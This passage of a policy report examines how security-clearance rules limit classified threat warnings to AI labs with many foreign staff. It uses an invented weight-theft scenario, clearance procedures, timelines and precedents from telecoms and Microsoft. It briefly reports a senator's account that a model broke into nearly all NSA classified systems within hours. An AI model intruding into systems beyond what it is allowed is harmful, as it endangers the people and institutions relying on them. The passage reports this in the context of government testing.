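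But these jobs serve OpenAI's government work, and a few advertisements are weak evidence about the engineers who monitor the company's network. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint republished, that its security team has experience in physical security, insider risk and information security. It is reasonable to guess that a team with this background includes a larger share of Americans than the research team does, especially if it has recruited from the intelligence agencies. The infrastructure engineers who maintain training software, however, probably come from the same kinds of universities and companies as the researchers, and there is no obvious reason for a smaller share of them to be foreign.

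### An invented 40-person team

The table below uses invented inputs for a hypothetical lab with 40 people in security and infrastructure, so the results are not estimates for any real company. The low assumptions describe a team that hires mainly from American government agencies and contractors. The high assumptions describe a team that resembles OpenAI's research staff, if Mulligan was using "U.S. persons" in the export-law sense and another tenth have green cards.

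| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | 8 (20%) | 24 (60%) |
| US citizens | 32 | 16 |
| Citizens who would fail the investigation or decline to apply | 4 (one in eight) | 4 (one in four) |
| Staff who could get a clearance | 28 | 12 |
| Staff who already have one | 7 (one in four of the 28) | 2 (one in six of the 12) |

If an agency called today, it could consider seven people under the low assumptions and two under the high ones. The usual checks on clearance level, compartment and need-to-know could reduce those numbers further.

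Citizenship explains much less of the problem in the low case than in the high case. In the low case, 33 of the 40 people could not hear the briefing. Eight of them are foreign nationals, and 21 are Americans who could get a clearance but don't have one. In the high case, 38 people could not hear it, and 24 of them are foreign nationals. Clearing every eligible American would let 28 of the 40 hear the briefing in the low case, but only 12 in the high case.

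Team totals also don't show which jobs the foreign nationals hold. Suppose the 24 foreign nationals in the high case are 3 of the team's 15 security specialists and 21 of its 25 infrastructure engineers. Only four infrastructure engineers are then citizens. If one of them would fail the investigation or decline to apply, an agency with a warning about the training software could find at most three people on the team who maintain that software and might get a clearance.

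## What is lost when only some staff can be briefed?

A lab with a few cleared employees can receive a classified warning, but the people briefed will often be managers or security specialists, and someone else will have to change the system. How much the lab loses depends on how much of the warning that person is told and what they must do in response.

The lab trains its models on a cluster of linked computers. Suppose the Chinese green-card holder, the Canadian on a work visa and the British researcher in London maintain the part of the cluster's management software that issues credentials, the digital keys a training job uses to open stored files. The lab's head of security is an American with a Top Secret clearance and access to the right compartment.

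A foreign intelligence service has found that the software still accepts some expired credentials. Its hackers use them to copy the weights of the lab's next model in small pieces, during the hour when the nightly backups run. They already have 40% of the weights and take another 4% each night, so they will finish in 15 nights. The NSA knows this because it is watching the server that receives the files.

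### From the agency to the engineer

The warning would travel roughly like this:

1. NSA analysts recognise the lab as the victim, and the agency decides that a warning is worth the risk to its source.
2. The agency checks the head of security's clearance, compartment and need-to-know, then briefs her in a secured room. She leaves her phone outside and takes no notes back to her office.
3. She asks what she may tell her colleagues. The agency consults the officials who control the source and approves a few unclassified sentences.
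4. She gives those sentences to an engineering manager, who assigns the three maintainers.
5. The maintainers ask which credentials are at risk, since when, and whether anyone has misused them. She knows the answers but has to go back to the agency before she can give any of them.

Most of the detail disappears when the agency approves the wording, and much of the delay comes from the questions afterwards.

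### What can she tell an uncleared colleague?

Every cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement that covers conversation as well as documents. Signers may not share classified information unless they have officially verified that the government has authorised the recipient to receive it, or the responsible agency has given them written permission. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an authorised official before repeating it.

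The warning keeps its classification even if she puts it in her own words, because Obama's 2009 order counts paraphrasing and restating as "derivative classification". If the secret is that hackers are reusing old credentials, she can't tell her engineers that, even without mentioning the NSA. Only an official with declassification authority can release the information. A leak doesn't declassify it, so she couldn't confirm the story to them even if a newspaper printed it.

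A briefed employee can still discuss the lab's own property and information. Instructions that don't state a secret but hint at one are harder to handle.

| What she wants to say | May she say it? |
|---|---|
| "A foreign service is copying our weights with expired credentials." | No |
| "I can't say why, but check how we handle expired credentials." | Only if the agency approves the wording, because it gives away the flaw |
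| "Replace every credential on the cluster tonight." | Probably, though she should check the wording with the agency first |
| "Our logs show large transfers during backup hours." | Yes, if the lab found this in its own logs, but she can't add that intelligence confirms it |

The last row is complicated because she would know to search the backup hours only from the briefing. It would be safer to ask for a review of all unusual transfers in the past month and let the engineers find the pattern. If one of them then guesses that a foreign government is responsible, she can't confirm it.

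### One warning, three levels of disclosure

The figures here are invented, like the rest of the example.

**Full disclosure.** Suppose the agency makes an exception and tells the three maintainers everything. They find the flaw within an hour and fix it before the second night. The hackers copy for one more night and end with 44% of the weights. A model missing more than half its weights won't run, though the stolen pieces might reveal something about its design. Because the engineers know about the backup hours, they also find a second account the hackers created to get back in.

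**Partial disclosure.** The agency approves two sentences: replace all cluster credentials, and review how the software checks them. The new credentials stop the hackers for one night, until some of them expire and become usable again. The engineers review the whole credential system and first repair two harmless weaknesses. They reach the real flaw on the sixth day, before that night's backups, but by then the hackers have copied on four more nights and have 56%. Nobody finds the second account, so the hackers return a month later.

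If the agency approves no wording for disclosure, the head of security knows about the theft but can't ask anyone to stop it, and the hackers finish on the fifteenth night.

| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to close the flaw | 1 day | 6 days | Not before the theft is complete |
| Weights stolen | 44% | 56% | 100% |
| Quality of the fix | Flaw closed, second account removed | Flaw closed, second account remains | No fix |
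| Risk of exposing the source | Highest | Lower | Lowest |

Partial disclosure does fairly well here because the NSA noticed the theft early. If the hackers had already copied 85% of the weights, four more nights would have given them the rest, while full disclosure would have stopped them at 89%. But if the flaw had been in commercial software and the vendor had published a patch, the instruction "install the patch tonight" would have worked as well as a full briefing.

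Part of the risk to the source comes from the repair itself, because such a precise fix can alert the hackers regardless of the engineers' citizenship. The citizenship rule addresses only the additional risk that one of the three repeats what they heard, by accident or under pressure. A lab can reduce the first risk by releasing the repair with twenty unrelated changes.

### Which decisions suffer most?

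Foreign engineers can block addresses and replace keys almost as well without being told why, provided the agency lets the lab use the information in time. To block an address, they need to know only the address. They need even less information to replace keys, because they can replace all of them without knowing which ones the hackers hold. Mistakes are also easy to fix. If a blocked address turns out to belong to a customer, someone can unblock it in minutes.

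Redesigning who can access the weights is much harder without knowing the threats. Stolen passwords, bribed administrators and tampered hardware require different defences, and each defence slows down someone's research. CSET warns that it could take years just to develop the option of securing some weights against state-level hackers, because labs have to protect models that untrusted users are constantly using.

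Redesigns also involve many people. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one source in a Reuters story that The Indian Express published. Even a lab with an efficient clearance programme couldn't brief a group that large. Its cleared staff could give the engineers an unclassified requirement based on the intelligence, such as "assume the attacker controls one administrator's account". But the engineers couldn't check whether the requirement fits the threat, or suggest a cheaper design that would stop the same attack.

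The loss may be greatest when a lab has to decide whether a threat justifies slowing its research. The head of security has seen the intelligence but can't explain it to the research leads, who know how far a month's delay would set back their work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. In a company where many people think that way, an executive who asks for a pause because of intelligence they can't share will have trouble persuading anyone. A vague warning could also lead a lab to stop work that the full report would have shown to be safe.

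### When the warning is about a colleague

Suppose the FBI tells the chief executive and the head of security that a Canadian engineer at the lab has taken money from a foreign intelligence service. The engineer's name came from an informant inside that service, where only four people know about the payments. Any sign that the lab suspects the engineer could lead the service to the informant.

Almost nobody at the lab, citizen or not, would hear of the accusation against the engineer, and the two people who know would struggle to act on it. His manager might have an innocent explanation for his odd hours, but they can't ask her. The personnel department will want a reason before it suspends him, and they can't give one. The accusation may be false, since informants exaggerate and investigators confuse similar names, but he can't answer it if he hasn't heard it. He wouldn't get even the written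 reasons that an American who is refused a clearance usually receives.

The lab's best course is probably to look for its own evidence. It could review the activity of all 25 people who can change the credential system, so that the suspect doesn't stand out. If it finds in the logs that he copied files he had no reason to open, it can act on that evidence and explain its decision to its lawyers and to him. If it finds nothing, it may have to leave him in place at the FBI's request while agents watch him. Restricting every foreign employee would also avoid singling him out, but it would penalise many innocent people and might alert him anyway.

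The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer who has pleaded not guilty over the hidden recording device, suggests how much evidence a company's own systems may hold. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A lab can log and investigate searches like these without government intelligence. The Indian Express reports that a member of the Saudi royal family he was often in touch with wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. It does not mention any agency warning OpenAI about him beforehand.

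### Classified findings about a lab's own model

The government also holds classified assessments of labs' own models, which the labs need. According to CSET, government testers were already using classified data to assess chemical and biological risks. President Trump's order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

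The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't specify which employees may read them, what clearances they would need, or whether foreign nationals could see an edited version. It also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a lab can't use it to demand an explanation. Companies can decline to submit a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026).

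It is unclear who decides what a lab may see. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The order's text lets the director decide which models are covered, but it does not specify who decides on sharing. Budd was writing about reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

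The finished framework might settle these points, but the public can't read it. The White House completed it by early August and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The labs know more than the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly commented on a draft, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has called the review of its Astra model "productive".

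If the NSA told a lab only that its model was over the threshold, the researchers who train the model to refuse dangerous requests would not know which tasks it completed, how much help the testers gave it, or whether it found new flaws or used well-known ones. Without those details, they might weaken all of its hacking abilities, making it less useful to defenders, or they might miss the ability that worried the NSA. A cleared colleague could read the report for them, but she would face the same limits as the head of security in the earlier example. At OpenAI, where Katrina Mulligan estimates that roughly half of the research team are not "U.S. persons", many of the people best able to act on the report could not read it.

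Some findings may be impossible to interpret without the classified details. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, according to Defense One (2026). The remark is second-hand and doesn't describe how the test worked. Anthropic's engineers wouldn't be able to tell from it whether their model was exceptionally capable or the networks were badly defended, and any details that would settle the question are likely to be classified because they describe weaknesses in government systems.

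Anthropic faced a limited version of the problem that same month, in an export-control dispute rather than through the new review. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, including access by its own foreign employees. According to *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026), the company said the government gave no specific details of its security concern. But Anthropic had seen a demonstration of one technique for getting round a model's safeguards, so it could reply that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's own account, but it shows why access to the evidence matters. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. In a later U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration how a company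 could rebut a finding and submit technical evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, act as independent assessors. These centres could catch a badly designed test, but the lab's uncleared researchers still couldn't read the results.

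Labs can test their own models, an advantage they lack against spies, because they can't reproduce an intercepted message. They can also get feedback from CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified environments but also support information-sharing to improve the companies' products, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. So a lab's builders may be able to rediscover much of what a classified report contains, but they would struggle with results that depend on secret targets or on flaws known only to the NSA.

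### What auditors found in other industries

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed 56 industry representatives as part of its work on how agencies share cyber threat information with banks, power companies and other infrastructure operators. Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010) reports that just 27% said they were getting timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent, and that industry officials complained about a lack of security clearances. Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Tensions Between Public, Private Sector* notes that only 16% said they had access to classified or sensitive information to a great or moderate extent.

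The complaint persisted in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), for which auditors questioned 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations. Thirteen of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a challenge, and ten named late sharing, according to MSSP Alert. One outside organisation said the FBI had briefed it about five months after the threat was identified. That delay is much longer than the 15 nights the hackers needed in the invented example.

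Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have been more positive. The IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024, though barriers remained, and that agencies had authorised clearances for the private sector "as needed". But the report assessed whether agencies followed the law, and a company that never got a clearance might disagree about what was needed.

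None of these findings separates the harm caused by missing clearances from the harm caused by other problems. A company can get a warning late because its staff lack clearances, because the agency is short of analysts, or because nobody at the agency thought to call. The audits show that clearances are a long-standing obstacle, but they can't show how many break-ins a briefing would have prevented.

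### Could agencies share most of it unclassified?

Some of the same evidence supports a more optimistic view. Defenders mainly need to know what to look for and what to fix, and agencies can often tell them without revealing how they found out. The Treasury already rewrites cyber threat intelligence at an unclassified level for banks. In one GAO survey, seven out of ten agency chief information officers said that faster declassification would do most to improve sharing, according to American Banker. CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* describes an earlier inspector general's report that listed over-classification among the main obstacles, which suggests that some of the secrecy protects very little. CSET argues that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can still teach labs the security practices they use at their own facilities.

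This view is convincing for blocking addresses, replacing keys and fixing known flaws, which probably make up most of a security team's daily work. It is weaker for the rarer decisions that depend on who the attacker is and how far they will go, because an agency often removes those details to protect its source. An unclassified version also has to arrive in time. In the example, if the NSA took three weeks to write one, the weights would already have been stolen.

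No public study measures what AI labs lose because some of their staff can't be briefed. A lab could roughly estimate the loss by running a drill with an old vulnerability. It would give one group of engineers all the details and another only the two sentences an agency might approve for release, then compare how long each group took to respond and what each missed.

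## How does a small cleared security team work inside a lab?

A cleared security team is a small group of employees with security clearances who receive classified briefings on behalf of a company whose other staff are mostly uncleared. In the example of the stolen weights, the head of security was the only member of the team, and the NSA could brief her because her lab had a facility clearance. A lab without a facility clearance has to get one in addition to clearing the team members, and nobody on the team can see classified information until both clearances are granted.

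### Getting the company cleared

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the contractor manual in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The sponsor must show that the lab needs classified information for government work, and can do so as early as the bidding stage. The lab must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct and keep enough cleared employees to run its security programme. Google DeepMind's London headquarters could not meet these conditions, but Google's American companies could.

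OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have a possible sponsor for a clearance in the Pentagon, which awarded each of them a contract worth up to $200 million in mid-2025. But contracting agencies often don't want to sponsor companies or don't know how, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, heard this from contractors and their trade groups, who would benefit from easier rules. An agency can also sponsor a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract or circumstance if it shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

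The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a separate programme for companies that it wants to warn about cyber threats. A 2015 executive order lets DHS clear people in the private sector and share classified information with them to protect critical infrastructure. Under federal regulations (eCFR), DHS has duties in this programme similar to those of a company's own security officer. The programme looks like a better fit for a lab that wants warnings but has no classified contracts. However, DHS chooses who takes part, and no frontier lab appears to have said publicly that it participates.

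A clearance obtained for a Pentagon contract gives the FBI someone to call when it wants to brief the lab about the lab's network, but it doesn't oblige the FBI to give such briefings.

### Key managers and uncleared directors

eCFR's *Procedures*, another section of the manual, requires a cleared company to have three security officials. The senior management official has ultimate responsibility for the cleared operation and cannot delegate it to a subordinate. The facility security officer directs the day-to-day protection of classified information. The insider threat official runs the programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak it. All three must be US citizens, except in exceptional circumstances, and must hold clearances at the level of the company's own. One employee may fill more than one post.

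The manual also covers anyone else who can influence the company's management, such as a director or a major shareholder. DCSA decides whether each of them needs a clearance or can be formally excluded from classified information. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person does not need access, will not have it, and cannot use their position to harm the company's classified work. A lab with a French co-founder on its board can still get a facility clearance this way.

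Excluding directors from classified information can make it harder for the board to act on that information. Suppose three of a lab's seven directors are excluded, and the cleared team learns that a foreign service plans to steal the next model during its release. The chief executive wants to delay the release by six weeks. She can't tell those three directors why, and she may need their votes.

A new chief executive can be excluded temporarily during vetting, as long as a cleared employee can carry out the executive's security duties. The facility security officer and the insider threat official cannot be excluded, even temporarily.

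### Foreign investors

DCSA must also check for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which exists when a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or disrupt classified work. FOCI matters to the labs because they have raised a lot of money abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic.

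Foreign ownership doesn't automatically prevent a clearance. DCSA considers how much control the investor has, which government might stand behind it, that country's record of espionage against the United States, and the sensitivity of the information involved. The usual remedies depend on the investor's power:

| Investor's position | Possible remedy | Effect on the company's access |
|---|---|---|
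| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | The board certifies each year that the investor is kept away from classified information | No specific limit |
| Right to a board seat, but Americans control the company | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared outside director | No limit |
| Effective control of the company | A special security agreement, which denies the investor a board majority | Top Secret, SCI and some other categories may need a separate finding that access serves the national interest |
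| Effective control, but the investor gives up its votes | A voting trust or proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the shares | No limit |

The test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is who can direct the company, so a lab does not fall under FOCI just because it employs hundreds of foreign engineers. But a lab that signs one of the agreements in the last three rows needs a technology control plan to keep those engineers away from classified material.

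The paperwork may be harder than the remedy. Companies must complete a form about their foreign ties, which includes a question about any agreements with foreign persons. At the March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, an industry representative complained that this question was so broad that answering it took companies months of internal work (NISPPAC, 2026). A lab with business customers in a hundred countries could find it very laborious to answer. According to MITRE, the review and any remedy commonly take 40 weeks or more.

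Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, explains that some companies avoid part of this by setting up a subsidiary that does only government work. This suits a lab that sells models to the Pentagon but is an awkward way to protect the parent company. DCSA processes the two companies separately. If it clears the subsidiary and excludes the parent, the subsidiary's employees hear the warning but can't stop a training run, because the people with that authority work for the parent.

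### Somewhere to hold the briefing

The lab doesn't need a secure room of its own, because the team can go to a government office. Permission to store classified material is separate from the facility clearance, and a team that only attends briefings can do without it. MITRE found that approval times for rooms suitable for SCI were uneven and unpredictable, and recommended more shared reading rooms hosted by the government. A lab in San Francisco would probably do best to use an existing room nearby at first, even if each briefing takes the team half a day.

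### How long does it take?

Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, that DCSA publishes no average time for facility clearances. Once DCSA accepts a sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its documents and 45 days to submit its managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. According to Jones, DCSA sends back 67% of packages as incomplete. DCSA aims to complete facility and foreign-ownership vetting within 14 days for 90% of cases and 30 days for the rest, which would be much faster than 40 weeks.

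The figures for personal clearances are better. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's times for contractors in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of government vetting, gives the government-wide average for the same quarter in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026). A later ClearanceJobs article has newer times for contractors.

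| Days to process a case | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, October to December 2025 | 156 | 227 |
| Whole government, October to December 2025 | 92 | 205 |
| Contractors, later in 2026 | 197 | 243 |

The figures for late 2025 leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If a lab puts forward four people, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling into that group, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will. SCI access adds time. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, estimates that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access can take from six months to more than a year.

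Clearance times may not fall soon, even though DCSA's investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret clearances, have sped up from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, and ClearanceJobs reported that adjudication, the stage after the investigation, was taking longer. All these numbers deserve some caution, because a 2023 inspector general's review cited by GAO found that several intelligence agencies had failed to record their processing times accurately.

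A lab's security team could hear its first Top Secret briefing roughly nine or ten months into the process if the foreign-ownership review and the managers' personal clearances overlap. A review that begins on the first day and takes 40 weeks ends on day 280. If the lab submits its managers' requests on day 45 and their Top Secret clearances take 243 days, the managers are cleared on day 288. If the review had to finish before the personal clearances began, the wait would be about seventeen months. Neither estimate includes the time needed to find a sponsor.

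Hiring people who are already cleared is much faster. The council reports that the Defense Department takes up to two days to accept a previously vetted person who moves to a new organisation. But an unresolved alert from the government's continuous checks can halt the move, and contractors complain that they have no reliable timeline for resolving one. Former officials may also have to start again, as Jones warns that a key manager who has been without a clearance for more than 24 months must complete a new application.

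### Who should be on the team?

A lab could probably manage with four people:

- **The security chief** receives most briefings, deals with the agencies and decides how to respond to ordinary threats. She could also be the facility security officer, but a deputy could take that job, which involves a lot of administration.
- **The infrastructure lead** knows how the training cluster works and which changes would break it.
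- **The insider-risk lead** handles warnings about employees and makes sure that an investigation is fair and discreet. This person could be the insider threat official.
- **One executive** can order costly action, such as pausing a training run or delaying a release, without first having to persuade someone who is uncleared. This would ideally be the senior management official.

The manual more or less requires three of these people, but not the infrastructure lead. The manual's purpose is to protect the government's secrets, and a company can do that without understanding its own training cluster. A lab that fills only the mandatory posts could therefore have a team that meets the legal requirements but can't tell whether a warning about its credential software is serious.

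The executive is the easiest member of the team to leave out, since senior people are busy and may dislike the clearance application. Speaking about executives' private lives, Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, told Reuters that "Security teams don't have a veto", according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. A security chief usually has no veto over the training schedule either.

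Even four people may be hard to find. In the hypothetical 40-person team, only two people already had clearances under the high assumptions. Past drug use could shrink the pool further. LawAI notes that the government's standards may disqualify or discourage candidates from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

### Turning a briefing into instructions

The team should do much of its work before any warning arrives. It needs an up-to-date map of the lab's systems and a list of emergency measures that engineers have already tested, such as replacing every credential or disconnecting a cluster. Engineers can then carry out a measure without debating whether it will work.

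Suppose the NSA now warns this team about the hackers who use expired credentials to copy the weights. A good response would go like this:

1. The security chief takes the infrastructure lead to the briefing. He asks which accounts the hackers use and how fast they copy, while the analysts who know are still in the room.
2. Before leaving, the two agree with the agency on what they may tell uncleared staff, and on who will answer questions that evening.
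3. They choose a measure that will work even if nobody else knows the reason. The infrastructure lead realises that new credentials would stop the hackers for only one night, so he proposes a limit on how much data can leave the weight store.
4. They write an order with a deadline and a test: by tonight, no more than 0.5% of the weights may leave the store in a day, except to approved servers, and an engineer must try to exceed the limit and fail.
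5. The maintainers carry out the order and report anything odd. The team takes their findings back to the agency and asks whether it can now release more.

The hackers have 40% of the weights and were taking 4% a night. Under the limit they would need another 120 nights for the rest, which would give the engineers time to find the flaw in an ordinary review. The order would also attract little attention. Anthropic announced restrictions on outbound traffic in May 2025 to help protect its model weights, so hackers who met a similar limit at another lab could not easily tell that anyone had detected them.

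The third step turned out differently because the infrastructure lead was involved. The security chief alone would probably have ordered new credentials, as she did in the earlier version of the example.

### What the labs are known to have

OpenAI has staff with security clearances, at least for its government customers. In February 2026, when it announced its agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it said cleared engineers would help the government use them and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. Anthropic introduced models for classified government work in June 2025, and supporting them presumably takes cleared employees too. Neither company appears to publish how many cleared employees it has, or whether any of them help protect its own network.

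Both companies have also recruited former officials. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic launched a national security advisory council in August 2025 and has added David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, according to The Straits Times. These people know what the agencies can do and whom to call. But their appointments aren't evidence that they hold current clearances or that an agency briefs them on threats to the company.

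Labs have also been hiring counterintelligence professionals. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, calls this new for frontier AI companies and puts most of the salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI has advertised for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. These hires are useful even if the lab has no cleared team, because a former intelligence officer can recognise a recruitment attempt without reading a classified report.

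### Cleared staff at telecom companies

Telecom companies have had groups like this for more than twenty years. When a foreign investor wants to buy into an American network, the government can require a security agreement before approving the deal. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre-optic network, had a 2003 agreement that required it to keep a group of cleared American citizens inside the company, the Washington Post reported in 2013. Only citizens screened by the government could handle its surveillance requests, and in many cases they could not tell the company's executives and directors about them. The company also had to run a network operations centre on American soil that officials could visit with 30 minutes' notice.

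Sprint accepted a different arrangement when SoftBank bought control of it in 2013. Its board had to include a government-approved security director.

These agreements show that a company with foreign owners and foreign staff can reserve certain jobs for cleared citizens and keep operating normally. The government can require this of a telecom company because the company needs federal approval for its licences and its foreign investors. A lab needs no licence to train a model, so for most labs a cleared team would be voluntary.

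The comparison is weaker for the work the team does, because Global Crossing's cleared staff mostly carried out requests that the government had already defined. A lab's team would have to work out how a warning applies to software that the lab wrote and changes every week, and then persuade colleagues to rebuild it. The government also has to enforce these agreements. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest owner is German, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some of that access promptly, as its agreement required.

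### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft's experience is a clearer warning. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that the company used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers could not access the systems directly, so American citizens with clearances, called "digital escorts", entered their commands for them. The data was sensitive but not classified.

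The escorts were supposed to stop anything harmful, but many could not recognise it. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, and some earned barely more than the minimum wage. An engineer described a task and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them in. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused the arrangement.

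Within days, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the department's cloud systems. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an outside audit of the programme and a separate investigation by the department. In September the department barred its vendors from using staff in China on its systems. In December President Trump signed a defence bill that put a similar ban into law, covering Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

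An escort takes instructions from an uncleared expert, whereas a lab's cleared team would give instructions to one. But both rely on the cleared person to judge the expert's work. If the security chief can't read the code, she has to trust a maintainer who tells her the credential software is now safe. Even an honest maintainer may have fixed the wrong thing, because only the security chief knows what the hackers were doing.

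Microsoft's programme also shows that when staff meet a citizenship rule, their lack of skill can go unnoticed. The escorts met the formal requirement, and the arrangement lasted for years.

### How a cleared team can fail

The team's most likely problem is too little technical expertise, because people who already have clearances tend to come from government, unlike most of the people who wrote the training software. The lab can fix this by choosing the infrastructure lead for technical skill and waiting for the clearance, rather than choosing an engineer who already has one. The drill with an old vulnerability would also test whether the team has enough expertise, if the team wrote the order for the uncleared engineers.

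Secrecy also makes the team's orders hard to question. An engineer who thinks an order will do more harm than good can't examine the reasons for it, and a security chief who has misread a report may never find out. An executive could cite secret intelligence to win an argument about the schedule. Every costly order should expire after a fixed period, such as two weeks, unless the responsible executive renews it. Engineers should be able to object to the method and get an answer, even if nobody can discuss the threat. Someone outside the team should be able to read the intelligence and check whether it supports the order. Companies with foreign investors often have to form a board committee of cleared directors for a related purpose, and a lab without such investors could form one voluntarily.

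A team of four also depends heavily on each member. If the infrastructure lead is on a flight when the NSA calls, the security chief has to guess again. If the lead leaves for a competitor, his replacement may wait eight months for a clearance. That is a real risk because demand for such people exceeds supply, according to a former Secret Service agent who spoke to Reuters. Each member needs a cleared deputy, so a team of four needs eight clearances. The 1995 order limits clearances to actual need, so the lab would have to justify the extra four. The lab could also pay a cleared security firm to keep an expert on call, similar to LawAI's proposal that the government pay cleared specialists a retainer so that it can use them immediately in a crisis.

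Resentment is harder to prevent. The Chinese green-card holder may have written most of the credential software, and now a colleague who knows it less well orders her to change it and won't say why. If the cleared staff also get better pay or more influence over research, she may reasonably conclude that the lab cares more about her nationality than her work. She might stop reporting odd things to the team, which would make everyone less safe. The lab can tell all its staff that federal rules determine who may receive classified information and that lacking a clearance doesn't reflect on anyone's loyalty. It can also keep clearances out of decisions about pay and promotion for jobs outside the team. Having clearances should not give the team a say over who may work on the models, and the engineers who know a system best should lead its repair, whatever their nationality.

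## What other routes exist for staff who cannot be cleared?

Engineers who carry out a cleared team's orders may still know very little about the threat. Agencies and labs have several ways to narrow that gap, but some help only Americans who have never had a clearance, which leaves out the Chinese green-card holder who wrote the credential software. Others include her but give her no intelligence. The Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen work on a classified contract, is little help because it excludes intelligence.

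### One-time read-ins

A one-time read-in temporarily permits an uncleared person to hear a particular classified briefing. In February 2018, ODNI, DHS and the FBI briefed election officials from all 50 states on what foreign adversaries intended to do to election systems and how to limit the damage. Not all of the officials had clearances. ODNI said they had received a "one-time limited read-in for a specific briefing", according to CyberScoop's *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*.

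Some attendees had to do more than that. Matthew Dunlap, Maine's secretary of state, had to give his fingerprints and get a clearance before attending the Friday session (Maine Secretary of State, *Secretary Dunlap attends classified DHS briefing on security of elections*, 2018).

Companies have also received classified briefings about elections. Nextgov's *State officials get classified briefings on election security* (2018) reports that in February 2018 officials briefed private-sector stakeholders as well as the states. That October, DHS held a classified briefing on cyber threats for a council of election companies, including makers of voting equipment and electronic poll books (DHS 2018). These companies resemble frontier labs more than state governments do, because they are private and write software that a foreign government might attack. DHS did not specify whether the companies'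 representatives had clearances or read-ins.

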